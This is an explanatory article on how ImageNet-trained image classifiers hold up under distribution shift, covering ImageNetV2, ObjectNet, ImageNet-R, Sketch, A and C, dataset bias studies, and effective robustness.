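# Why image models trained on large datasets such as ImageNet work on different test data, and where they stop working

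## What do distribution shift and transfer mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "beagle" or "teapot". Most modern ones are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures, called the training set. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on a test set of pictures not used in training.

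People mostly want to use a classifier on pictures that are in neither its training set nor its test set. A distribution describes how likely each combination of picture and label is in a given setting, and a dataset is a sample from a distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on (the source) and the one it is used on (the target). Transfer is good performance on the target that results from what the model learned on the source. Much of the research on shift and transfer is about models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs.

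### What a test score guarantees

High accuracy on the training set is no evidence of learning, because a program that stored every training picture with its label would score 100% there and have to guess on the next picture. Researchers therefore use a test set, and assume that the training and test pictures are all drawn independently from the same distribution. Statisticians call this i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

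Under that assumption the test score comes with a guarantee. Call the distribution $P$ and the classifier $f$. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a random picture from $P$:

$$\epsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Nobody can observe the true error $\epsilon(f)$, but each test picture is like a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with probability $\epsilon(f)$, so the share of wrong answers among $n$ pictures has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this bound to calculate how many test pictures are needed. With 2,500 pictures, the standard deviation is at most one percentage point. With 10,000, it is at most half a point, so the test error lies within one point of the true error about 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any finite sample, raises the number needed for this accuracy to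 roughly 15,000.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however its developers trained it, as long as the test pictures come from $P$ and the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Training on pictures from $P$ is a reason to hope for a good score, but the guarantee doesn't require it. If researchers score 20 classifiers on one test set, they can no longer rule out that at least one score is misleading. If they use one classifier's score to design the next, the test pictures are no longer a fresh sample for the new classifier.

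When the distribution changes, the test score still estimates an average over $P$, but the user cares about an average over some other distribution $Q$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but everyone starts calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Any guarantee about accuracy on $Q$ therefore needs an assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$, and learning theory's error bounds for shifted data all depend on one. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out data from the source, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on data from anywhere else.

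### ImageNet

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect pictures for most of the nouns in English. Its builders took their classes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms into sets, and searched for the words on several image search engines. Each query returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they varied the queries. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of "whippet", for which they also searched "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the queries in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

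Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then compared each candidate with a definition of the class and confirmed or rejected it. Several people voted on each picture, and harder classes needed more votes. A picture of a Burmese cat, for example, might need five voters, far more than one labeled simply as a cat. Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 of the competition's test pictures and found 5 wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%. That figure covers less than it seems to because, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, the workers only confirmed that the named object was present and never saw alternative labels. A photograph of a laptop and a coffee mug on a desk could be accepted as a laptop, a coffee mug or a desk.

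By August 2014 the full ImageNet database held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 classes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the smaller dataset from the 2012 version of an annual competition, which used 1,000 of the classes. That dataset has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. The organizers keep the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation pictures and call that the test score. The 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

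The ImageNet organizers collected the validation and test pictures separately from the training set, using the same procedure, rather than splitting them off at random. They also took exactly 50 validation pictures per class, while the training set has between 732 and 1,300 per class. So even ImageNet's own validation and test sets meet the i.i.d. assumption only approximately.

The competition also made deep learning widely known. Entrants could list five classes per picture and got credit if one was right. The winning entry of 2011 had an error of 25.8% on this measure. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, later known as AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later the vast majority of entries were networks of the same general kind.

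### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The probability of drawing an image $x$ with label $y$ factors as either $P(x)\,P(y|x)$ or $P(y)\,P(x|y)$. Each textbook type of distribution shift changes one factor in one of these products.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be tested on cartoons of them. The images look different, but a cat is still labeled "cat".

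Label shift means that some classes become more or less common, so $P(y)$ changes, while the pictures within each class look the same as before, so $P(x|y)$ does not. For example, more patients have flu in winter than in July, but flu produces the same symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) argues that the label shift assumption suits recognition tasks in general, because the object causes the picture. Label shift alone can raise or lower accuracy substantially. Suppose a classifier always gets 90% of beagles and 60% of whippets right. Its overall accuracy is 75% on an even mix, 87% with nine beagles to every whippet, and 63% with the proportions reversed.

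In concept shift, the labels change meaning, so $P(y|x)$ changes. For example, people in different regions of the United States call the same soft drink "soda", "pop" or "coke".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For covariate shift, developers can weight each training picture by $Q(x)/P(x)$, so that pictures more common in the target than in training count for more. This fails when the target contains pictures that had no chance of appearing in training, such as cartoons when the training set has only photographs. Label shift is easier to correct because it needs only one weight per class, and developers can estimate those weights from unlabelled target pictures if they know which classes the model tends to confuse. An abrupt concept shift usually requires new labels and retraining. Real shifts usually combine more than one type. For example, going from web photographs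 to phone snapshots changes the lighting, the framing and the mix of subjects.

### Three claims that go by the name of transfer

Suppose a network has learned 120 dog breeds from ImageNet and correctly names the breed in 90% of held-out ImageNet pictures. (The numbers in this example are invented.) An animal shelter wants to use the network on phone snapshots of its dogs.

The strongest possible claim is that the unchanged network will also classify 90% of the snapshots correctly. This is what most people mean when they ask whether a model "generalizes".

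A more modest claim is that models keep their ranking on new data, even if their accuracy falls. Suppose a rival network scores 85% on ImageNet pictures, less than the first network, and on the snapshots the first scores 78% and the rival 71%. Both lost accuracy, but a shelter that chose its network by ImageNet score still chose the better one. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their order hardly changed.

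Transfer can also mean that what a network learned on one task helps it learn another. Suppose the shelter now wants to sort cats by breed. It replaces the network's last layer, which assigns dog breeds, with a new one for cat breeds. It can then continue training the whole network on a few thousand labelled cat pictures, which is called fine-tuning, or train only the new layer on them and leave the rest unchanged, which is called a linear probe. Both methods rely on the network's features, the intermediate quantities (responses to fur, ears, outlines) that it computes before assigning a class. Transfer succeeds if the resulting network classifies cats better than one trained only on the cat pictures, regardless of how well the original classified dogs, at the shelter or elsewhere.

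Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, say this last kind of transfer led people to value ImageNet as a source of features, when they had previously valued it as a hard test. Soon after 2012, researchers found that features learned from ImageNet helped on other tasks, and it became common to train a model on ImageNet first (pretraining) and then on the real task.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. If every model kept its accuracy exactly, the models' ranking would also stay the same, but the ranking can stay the same even when every model loses much of its accuracy. A network could be useless on dim snapshots and still be an excellent starting point for classifying cats, because fine-tuning gives it labelled examples of the new task, while it had no labelled examples of dim snapshots.

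### The older worry about dataset bias

Before deep learning, there was good reason to expect little transfer of any kind. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) drew 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets and trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset a picture came from. It got 39% right, against 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added data. If the datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, no classifier could beat guessing. Some of the difference was deliberate, since some datasets contained whole scenes and others single objects, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier got 61%, against 20% for guessing. Racing cars were overrepresented in ImageNet, and side views in Caltech-101.

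Networks can still tell larger datasets apart. Liu and He trained a modern network on a million pictures from each of three web collections, and it named the source of a picture correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Researchers dispute how much of this accuracy comes from what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the collections differ in typical resolution and that resizing pictures to a common size leaves traces. They trained classifiers on the same task and then tested them on meaningless computer-generated textures. The textures were 100 pixels square, a size common in one of the collections, DataComp, and the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to it. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped real pictures by content, without using the dataset names, the groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the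 time. This method probably underestimates the difference, since pictures don't necessarily cluster by dataset, and a linear probe on the same features reached 66.91%. Even so, 84.7% seems to overstate how much the datasets differ in content.

The differences that make datasets recognizable are harmful only if they stop a classifier trained on one dataset from working on the others. Torralba and Efros tested this with six datasets. For each dataset, they trained a classifier to find pictures containing a car, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, and then ran it on all six. They scored the results by average precision, which is 100 if every car picture ranks above every other picture and about 5 for a random order.

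| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the other five | Trained on the other five, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

On average, a classifier's score fell by 48% when it was tested on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Torralba and Efros emphasize this drop, which reflects both the bias of the training set and the difficulty of the test pictures. In the same experiment with people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), apparently because two of the others were very easy. The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing classifiers with different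 training sets on the same test pictures, and the drop looks just as bad. On ImageNet's car pictures, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while those trained on other datasets averaged 29.4. PASCAL VOC was the only one of the six datasets where a classifier trained elsewhere did better than the dataset's own, with the ImageNet classifier scoring 36.0 and the PASCAL VOC classifier 35.2.

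Torralba and Efros found this surprising because most of the datasets came from the Internet. They suspected several causes: keyword searches return particular kinds of pictures, photographers frame objects alike (nearly every mug in a Google image search had its handle on the right), annotators draw the borders of a class differently, and datasets differ in what they include as examples of "not a car". They also calculated that, for a classifier meant for PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe car example was as useful as 0.26 PASCAL examples, so an improvement that took 12,500 PASCAL examples would take nearly 50,000 from LabelMe. They judged the datasets of the day "better than nothing, but not by much" as training material for the real world.

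"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) used classifiers with hand-designed features, trained on a few hundred cars, and acknowledged that these might be partly to blame for the poor transfer. But it did not expect better algorithms to fix everything. If a dataset contains only racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car. ImageNet was collected through keyword searches, like the other datasets, and a car classifier trained on it lost 40% of its score when tested on them. Given these results, it was reasonable to expect a similar loss from the neural networks that came next.

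## How much accuracy do ImageNet models lose on new images of the same classes?

The mildest way to change a test set is to rebuild it by the same method. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet to create ImageNetV2. They took new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's builders had used, and followed the original search queries as closely as the records allowed. They kept only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because the look of objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed since then.

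Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 candidate pictures for one class, with its definition and a Wikipedia link, and clicked on every picture that showed the class. Their instructions, like the original ones, were to ignore clutter and skip drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who clicked on it. Each grid also contained at least six pictures from the old validation set, so the same workers rated old and new pictures side by side.

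Recht and colleagues then picked ten new pictures per class to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 pictures. They tested published models on these pictures without changing the models.

| Model | Accuracy on the old test set (%) | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) | Loss (points) |
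|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep learning) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (the best on the old set) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

These losses are far smaller than those Torralba and Efros found between datasets, but large for a test set designed to match the original. ResNet-152 made about one and a half times as many mistakes on the new images as on the original ones. On the competition's easier measure, which allows five guesses, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best entry of 2013 scored 89% on the original images, so Recht and colleagues compare the drop to losing about five years of progress.

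The researchers also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. Two of them did the job of the student labelers who had built the original, and the 2,000 new pictures became known as CIFAR-10.1. Models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an ordinary ResNet fell from 93.5% to 85.2%.

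### Bad luck, overfitting or different pictures

Three things could lower a score on a rebuilt test set. Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from a distribution $P$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $Q$, and write $A$ for a model's accuracy on each. The loss then splits into three gaps:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_P)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_Q)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_Q - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

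The sampling gap is the difference in accuracy due to chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, it stays within two percentage points even at 99.99% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point loss.

The adaptivity gap comes from overfitting to the old test set, which developers had reused for years to choose between designs. Some of the chosen designs may have suited only those pictures, which would have made their old scores too high. The distribution gap comes from a real difference between the old and new test sets, such as a larger share of difficult pictures in the new one.

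Nobody can measure $A_P$, so the scores of a single model can't separate adaptivity from a change in the pictures. The scores of many models can help, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old pictures. If overfitting were to blame, part of each new gain on the old set should vanish on the new one. Recht and colleagues plotted all their models, and the points lay close to a straight line:

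$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model with 60% accuracy on the old set scores about 46% on the new set, and a model with 80% scores about 69%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old set therefore corresponds to slightly more than one point on the new set, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope of 1.07 to 1.19. If models had increasingly overfit to the old set, the slope would have been below 1. On CIFAR-10, where developers could try many more designs because training takes little compute, the slope was 1.69.

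Recht and colleagues point out that this argument can't rule out tuning that inflated every model's old score by the same amount, because the slope would look the same. Ruling that out would take a test set split off at random from the original collection and kept hidden, and they knew of none for either benchmark. They guessed that years of reuse did so little damage because researchers may interact with the test set in too limited a way to learn its quirks, and because the networks they train may be too similar for selection among them to matter much.

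### How the choice of pictures changes the score

If the pictures caused the drop in accuracy, it should be possible to raise accuracy by choosing different ones. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the rule for picking ten images per class.

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old set's selection frequencies (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
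| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from one source, but average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That difference is about as large as the accuracy range across all the tested convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. Testing on new Flickr pictures could therefore show a loss or a gain in accuracy, depending on a detail of the cleaning procedure.

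The drop in the first row is also puzzling. Models did 12 points worse on the matched set than on the old validation pictures, although the new pictures were no harder as measured by selection frequency. In the same experiment, the average selection frequency was 0.73 for the matched set and 0.71 for the old pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) solved most of the puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select a picture. If 60% of all workers would select it, at least eight out of ten will do so about one time in six. Matching two groups of pictures on such noisy estimates does not make their true selection rates match if the groups differed to begin with. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If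 you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and have the same record as the trick coins, even though they are still fair.

Flickr search results contain many poor examples of a class, so a candidate picture that eight of ten annotators selected was often a mediocre one that had received more votes than usual by chance. The original validation pictures had already passed ImageNet's quality check, so one with the same score was more likely to be a good picture that had received fewer votes than usual.

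A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the true selection frequencies $s$ of the candidates and of the old pictures follow beta distributions (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $(\alpha,\beta)$ and $(\alpha+1,\beta)$. If $n$ workers rate each picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

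With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the matched set is distributed like the old pictures and 29% like the unfiltered search results. The 29% share shrinks as more workers vote but never reaches zero.

To check this on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each picture again. The old pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set did contain less obvious examples. They also repeated the matching with the 2019 votes, using five workers per picture instead of ten. This noisier matching made the new set harder, as the theory predicts, and the accuracy loss grew from 12 points to 14.

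They then estimated what models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new pictures with the 40-worker ratings cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. That figure is still too high because even 40 ratings are noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6. Fitting an explicit model of the noise gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The same adjustment lowered the slope of the line from 1.13 (by their own calculation) to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. This slope no longer clearly supports the claim that newer models lose less, but it also shows no sign of the diminishing returns that growing overfitting would cause.

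About eight of the twelve points therefore come from a larger share of less obvious pictures. The models still got those pictures wrong, and users don't check whether a photograph is typical before giving it to a model, so the correction changes only the explanation for the drop. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3.6 points may come from differences between individual workers, which they did not model, and from the old pictures having passed two rounds of human filtering while the new ones passed only one. Some real overfitting or other differences between the pictures could also contribute.

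### People lose almost nothing

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that people don't lose accuracy on the new pictures, as they should if the pictures were harder for everyone. Five people trained for weeks on the 1,000 classes, with special exercises for hard groups such as terriers and monkeys. They then labeled 1,000 pictures from the old set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it named any valid class in the picture, so "desk" could be correct even if the official label was "monitor".

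All five people scored within one point of their accuracy on the original images. The weakest went from 91.9% to 91.1% and the strongest from 97.3% to 96.5%, while one did half a point better on the new images. Shankar and colleagues found that every model lost at least 5 points on the same measure. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and a network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the original set and 89% on the new one.

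The experiment tested only five people, all of whom had co-written the paper. Three of them had earlier worked on the labels of these pictures, though they avoided the pictures for six months before the test. With 1,000 pictures per set, each score is uncertain by one or two points, and because everyone labeled the same pictures, the five similar results are not independent confirmations. People may have lost a point or two on the new pictures, but a loss as large as the models' is implausible. A smaller test by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion.

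This fits the finding about selection frequency if "less obvious" means less obvious at a glance. A crowd worker skims 48 small pictures for a few cents, while a trained labeler studies one picture at a time with a guidebook. Networks apparently misclassify the same pictures that skimming workers miss, but a careful person can still label them correctly.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) that the loss is mostly an artifact of allowing one label per picture. The 315 models they tested lost 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 when only the official label counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the models lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues explain this by the share of pictures with several valid labels, which was about 48% in ImageNetV2 and 16% in the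 original set.

But those two percentages come from different labeling projects. If the people who relabeled ImageNetV2 accepted more labels per picture than those who relabeled the old set, the loss would shrink for that reason alone. Shankar and colleagues, who labeled both sets, found several valid labels in 34.4% of the new pictures they sampled and 30.0% of the old ones, as Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge. With the same standard for both sets, the models still lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Allowing only one correct label per picture therefore seems to explain part of the published loss, but probably not most of it.

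For models trained on ImageNet alone, the loss in accuracy has hardly changed since 2019. *Separators for Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining in Vision Mamba* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-B, a network of a type that did not exist in 2019. It scores 83.5% on the old test set and 72.5% on ImageNetV2, as the 2019 formula predicts.

### Odd angles and cluttered rooms

On ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, the leading models of the time did about 40% to 45% worse than on ImageNet, measured on the 113 classes the two datasets share. Pictures on Flickr tend to show objects in the usual way, such as a chair on its legs or a teapot on a table. ObjectNet avoids this. Mechanical Turk workers photographed the objects with a mobile app, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes the pictures as showing a variety of backgrounds, rotations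 and viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes and no training set, because its makers intended it only for testing.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) disputes that figure. Many ObjectNet pictures show the labeled object among other things in a room, and Barbu and colleagues tested the models on the whole scene. A model that answers "pillow" for a picture of a hammer on a bed might have recognized the hammer too. The paper reports that performance improved by 20% to 30% when the models were given only the labeled objects, cut out of the pictures.

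That test probably understates the loss, because cutting out the object removes the clutter and shows the model where to look. In use, the model would have to find the object itself, as it already must in the many ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. The original figure overstates how much odd angles reduce accuracy.

High scores on ObjectNet also need careful interpretation, because the standard version of the test keeps only the classes shared with ImageNet and so rewards models that do well on those classes in particular. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced a large model trained on pictures and video with text, notes this problem and therefore also reports results on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

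### Drawings, toys and sketches

Workers labeling images for ImageNet were instructed to leave out drawings and paintings. ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") collects images of this kind. It has 30,000 pictures from 200 of ImageNet's classes, including cartoons, paintings, origami, toys and video game graphics (*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, 2026). These pictures usually preserve an object's shape but often change its texture and color. When ImageNet-R came out, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified about 8% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and about 64% of the renditions.

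ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches collected by searching the web, about 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It is a harder test than ImageNet-R because it has five times as many classes to confuse. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, DINO correctly classifies 25.5% of the sketches and 37.0% of the ImageNet-R images, according to *DINOv2* (2023). STAR-B, from 2026, gets 36.4% and 49.1%.

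Both test sets come close to pure covariate shift, of the kind that reweighting the training pictures can't correct.

### Why ImageNet-A is different

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unedited photographs from 200 classes, and models classify them very poorly. DenseNet-121, a common network, scored about 2% when the dataset was released. This score does not mean that a change of scene lowered the network's accuracy by 70 points or more.

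ImageNet-A contains only the photographs from a larger collection that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50 had to score close to zero on it, however easy the original collection was. Another model's score depends on how much its mistakes overlap with ResNet-50's. Suppose that two models each classify 80% of a collection correctly, and someone keeps only the 20% that the first one misclassified. The second model scores 0% on the remaining images if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, and 80% if its mistakes are unrelated.

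ImageNet-A contains pictures selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a very low score, such as DenseNet-121's, is evidence that a model fails on the same pictures as ResNet-50. The two models have similar designs and were trained on the same data. A rising score can mean that models have become better at hard pictures or that they have become less like ResNet-50, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The other test sets don't have this problem, because nobody chose their pictures based on one model's errors. ImageNet-A is still useful for comparing newer models with each other, but the difference between a model's ImageNet and ImageNet-A scores doesn't measure how much accuracy it loses because of the distribution shift.

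### Damaged and recaptured pictures

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C from the existing ImageNet validation pictures, using a computer to damage them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. The objects, framing and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the damage. Recht and colleagues remark that their own test set is quite different, because models lose accuracy on it although nobody can identify how its pictures differ from the original ones.

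ImageNet-C results are usually reported as error relative to AlexNet, which is set at 100, so lower is better. ResNet-50 scored about 77 when the benchmark was released. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports 31.4 for the largest version it tested of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled web images. Much of the original accuracy loss has gone, at least for computer-generated damage.

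Damage from real cameras can be worse. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers, including recent image-text models, on photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed out, under 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions. They call a condition mild if the models average at least 40% accuracy. In the extreme conditions, the average is below 20%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a bad enough exposure would hide the object from a person too.

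A model's response to artificial damage partly predicts which pictures it will get wrong under real damage. Wei and colleagues took pictures that a model had classified correctly, damaged them artificially, and ranked them by the model's uncertainty on the damaged versions. The fifth with the highest uncertainty contained 67% of the failures that later occurred under mild screen conditions and 45% of those under mild print conditions, compared with the 20% expected in a random fifth.

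### Photographs from other countries and poorer homes

ImageNet's pictures come from people who post photographs online, and the same classes of object look different elsewhere. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, labeled with each household's income. In 2019 Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested several companies' image-recognition services on it. The services were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on objects from the United States than on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso, and they were less accurate on objects from poor homes than on those from rich ones.

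Some errors came from the objects themselves. Soap may be liquid in a pump bottle in a British bathroom but a plain bar in a Nepalese home, and several services labeled the bar as food. Other errors came from the surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. The commercial services were not ImageNet models, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But the cause, a training set in which "soap" nearly always looks one way, applies to ImageNet too. The simple correction for label shift doesn't work here, because the pictures within each class also change.

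### Which losses have shrunk

Most progress on these test sets has come from models trained on much larger collections of web images. The table compares STAR-B, which was trained only on ImageNet's training images, with three sizes of DINOv2. The DINOv2 figures are from *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
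|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-B (2026) | 83.5 | 49.1 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| DINOv2, small | 81.2 | 53.4 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| DINOv2, base | 83.4 | 63.9 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.3 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 71.4 |

STAR-B and the base version of DINOv2 are equally accurate on ImageNet, but DINOv2 scores about 15 points higher on renditions, 14 on sketches and 20 on ImageNet-A. Besides their data, the two models differ in how they were fitted to ImageNet, which can affect accuracy on other test sets. DINOv2's developers fitted only a linear classifier, while Liu and colleagues adjusted their whole network.

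A third network, Proteus, trained only on ImageNet's images, but it learned to imitate the features of a larger DINOv2 model. The base version scores 84.9% on ImageNet, 63.4% on renditions and 51.0% on sketches, almost the same as DINOv2. So a network can do well on sketches without training on a large collection that contains them, if it imitates a network that trained on one. Web collections contain many cartoons and drawings, so these test images may not have differed much from DINOv2's own training data.

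The accuracy loss on renditions has nearly disappeared for the largest image-text models. *DINOv2* reports 87.8% for OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned pictures, about four points below ResNet-50's 92% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. OpenCLIP scores only 66.4% on sketches, though that test has all 1,000 classes. It also scores lower than the large DINOv2 model on ImageNet-A and on corrupted pictures, so no single kind of web training was best on every test.

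The loss on ImageNetV2 has been harder to reduce than these, though it was the smallest to begin with. In the comparison with people, ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points, a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures lost 5.9, and another network, AdvProp, lost 5.3 without the extra pictures.

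## Why does accuracy on one test set predict accuracy on another?

The models tested on ImageNetV2 scored lower than they had on ImageNet, but a model's ImageNet score predicts its ImageNetV2 score to within about a percentage point. This doesn't follow from the definition of distribution shift. Two networks that both score 78% on ImageNet could get different pictures right, and one could then do much better than the other on a new set of pictures.

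In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked how far the pattern extends. They tested 204 published ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificially damaged pictures and seven sets of unmodified photographs or video frames. They fitted lines to the results of the 78 "standard" models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet pictures with no special method for robustness.

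r² is the share of the variation in the models' scores on a new test set that a fitted line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet's photos show objects at odd angles in cluttered rooms. For still frames from two video collections, it was 0.95 and 0.83. The second collection's categories match ImageNet's poorly, which probably explains its lower r².

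### Effective robustness

If accurate models do better on every test set, a high score on shifted pictures is weak evidence that a model handles the shift well. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points where the first loses only 5.

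To compare the two models fairly, we need to know what ordinary models with the same standard accuracy would have scored. Write $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ for a model's accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets, and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the trend of standard models predicts from a standard accuracy of $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

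Suppose the trend predicts 66% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 77% for one with 90% (both predictions are invented). The first model's effective robustness is then +9 points (75 − 66) and the second's is −1 (76 − 77).

A training method can raise effective robustness just by lowering a model's accuracy on standard pictures, because the trend then predicts lower accuracy on the shifted ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures altered to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. In one test, a model had to label a video frame and its near-identical neighbors correctly. Adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points above the trend on average, but the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower than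 an ordinary ResNet-50.

The collection included 86 models trained or designed with some method for robustness, but these methods gave little or no effective robustness on new photographs. Robustness to artificial changes in images also poorly predicted robustness on real photographs. Across the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to computer-generated corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

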